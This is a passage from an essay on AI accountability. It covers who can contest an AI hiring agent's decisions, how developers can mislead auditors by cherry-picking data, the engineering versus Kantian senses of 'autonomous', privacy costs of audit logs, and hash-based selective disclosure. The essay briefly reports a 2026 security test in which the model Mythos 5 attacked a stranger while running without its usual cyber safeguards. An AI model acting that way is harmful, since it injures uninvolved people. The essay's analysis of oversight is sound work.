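Stanford Law School proposes to judge accountability by who can "act, contest, obtain an explanation, and compel correction". To meet this demanding test, the retailer would need to give applicants the relevant evidence and access to someone with the authority to reverse a rejection before the job is filled. In the Cigna case, patients received a vague letter and had to go through an appeal process before they could dispute the decision.

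Buyers have more power than applicants, but they too may have little to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers. Outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them using the information the developers had released. These were claims about models. A company buying an agent could negotiate for more information, though a small firm buying a standard product probably couldn't.

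Auditors usually have the skill, but the company they audit can mislead them if it chooses what they see. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, which defends verification, concedes that a company can cherry-pick the data it submits or include decoys. It therefore calls for verifiers to know where the hardware is and where the machine generates and stores its data. The risk of cherry-picking is another reason for the hiring agent's auditor to draw any sample from the gateway's list.

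Regulators can impose the most serious consequences, but they may also use the systems they need to scrutinise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns that agencies may depend on vendors for access to frontier AI, and suggests that governments may have to develop their own systems for core functions. That would be very expensive, so a more realistic option for most agencies is to require access to records in the purchase contract, while they can still choose another vendor.

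One way to narrow these gaps is to let skilled people act for those who lack the skill. A union, an ombudsman or a consumer group could examine many applicants' cases together and notice a pattern that no single applicant could see. It would need a legal right to the records or the retailer's consent.

### The human decisions behind an "autonomous" system

Someone with full access to an agent's log may still look for responsibility in the wrong place. *The Accountability Vacuum* (2026), an article on AIhub, argues that people confuse two meanings of "autonomous". In engineering the word can mean that a system operates without continuous human direction, while in the Kantian tradition it describes a rational agent that adopts moral principles on reflection. The article argues that no current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense, and that attributing a failure to a system's "autonomous nature"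 diverts attention from the people who decided how to train it, what to permit and where to deploy it.

In the July 2026 security test, for example, it would be accurate in the engineering sense to report that Mythos 5 "autonomously" attacked a stranger. But that report would omit that AISI had left internet access on and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The model's transcript could show every step of the attack without showing who made those choices or what they knew about the risks.

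Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *from* a system, such as its logs, from records *about* it, such as documents on how an organisation commissioned, tested and deployed it. Most evidence of human decisions is in the second group. If the hiring agent rejects everyone with a gap in their employment, its log might record the rule being applied thousands of times. The applicant's lawyer would want the email in which a manager approved the rule, and any warning the manager ignored.

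Some failures have no such email behind them. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and it would be unfair to say that an engineer chose the attack. But people did choose to build, test and release a system whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict, and a forum can ask whether they took enough care.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) explains why punishment after the event works differently for agents. A human operator may be careful because a bad decision could damage their career. When an agent makes a bad decision, the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it, not on the component that selected the action. Liability can discipline the organisation, but it doesn't deter in the same way at the moment of action. DeBardeleben therefore treats the problem as one of reliable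 infrastructure, with independent monitoring and review. This is a strong reason to value a gateway that can block a bad payment over a log that only helps to assign blame for it.

### What the evidence costs in privacy

Records detailed enough to expose careless approvals can also be used to monitor the people who give them. The timestamps that show a recruiter approving a rejection every second could let a manager rank recruiters by speed. The slowest recruiters, who may be the most careful, would then have a reason to hurry, so using the accountability records this way would make the retailer's reviews worse.

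This kind of reuse may be common. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 74% of respondents said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, while only 18% were concerned about potential data reuse. Sixteen percent said their organisations had to record information they would prefer not to.

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a system collects, keeps and redacts evidence, not as part of auditability. That is reasonable as a definition, but a deployer can't maximise auditability first and deal with privacy afterwards. The deployer may need to tell an applicant why the agent rejected her without revealing other applicants' files or the recruiter's working habits.

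Data minimisation is the simplest response. To report review times, the retailer could keep the number of seconds between opening and approving each application and drop the recruiter's name from the auditor's copy. This would show the problem without identifying whom to discipline. If the auditor later needs a name, the retailer can supply it for that case under stricter rules.

Selective disclosure lets the retailer prove part of a record while hiding the rest. For each field f in the record, the retailer chooses a long random number s and puts only this hash in the tamper-evident log:

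c = H(s ‖ f)

To disclose a field, the retailer gives the applicant f and s, and she computes the hash and compares it with c. She can confirm the stated reason for her rejection this way without learning the recruiter's name, because she can't test guesses at the name without the random number for that field.

This works well for one person's case, but the retailer still decides what to disclose. To check a claim about every rejection, an auditor needs the relevant fields for all of them, or at least for a sample the auditor chose. If the retailer logged a false reason, that reason would still match its hash.

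People can misuse even a well-protected log if they have the keys to it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) addresses this for AI services that process private data in TEEs by making a provider's access to user data leave a record. The design assumes that the provider won't hide its disclosures in coded declarations, because the declarations would remain available for later scrutiny. Users may also be unable to tell deliberate tampering from accidental data loss, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The protection therefore depends on someone eventually examining the declarations, and on the provider having something to lose if someone does.

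### Where the defenders are right

Defenders of verification can accept nearly all of this and reply that evidence is necessary for accountability, even if it isn't sufficient. Their reply is strongest when a capable forum already exists and the parties disagree about what happened. If Dana's vendor says she approved account 9073 and she says she approved 1142, an independent record of the grant could settle which one she approved, and a court could then apply the contract. Without the record, the party with more money and patience might win.

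Outsiders are better off with verification than without it, even though companies can manipulate it. The employee who changed records before an audit would have found it easier to hide what happened if nobody had kept any. Most of the loopholes are reasons to have a second party keep records, let the auditor choose the sample, or state the claim more honestly.

The reply is weaker when nobody disputes the facts. If the retailer openly rejects everyone with an employment gap, the dispute is about whether that rule is fair, and more evidence that the agent applied it correctly won't settle it. The reply also fails if the retailer offers its verified approval rate as a substitute for an appeal.

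Before paying for more verification, an operator or regulator should therefore ask who would receive a bad result and what they could do about it. If the retailer's auditor found 50 careless rejections and nobody had the authority to reopen them, the retailer should fund an appeals desk before adding more verification.
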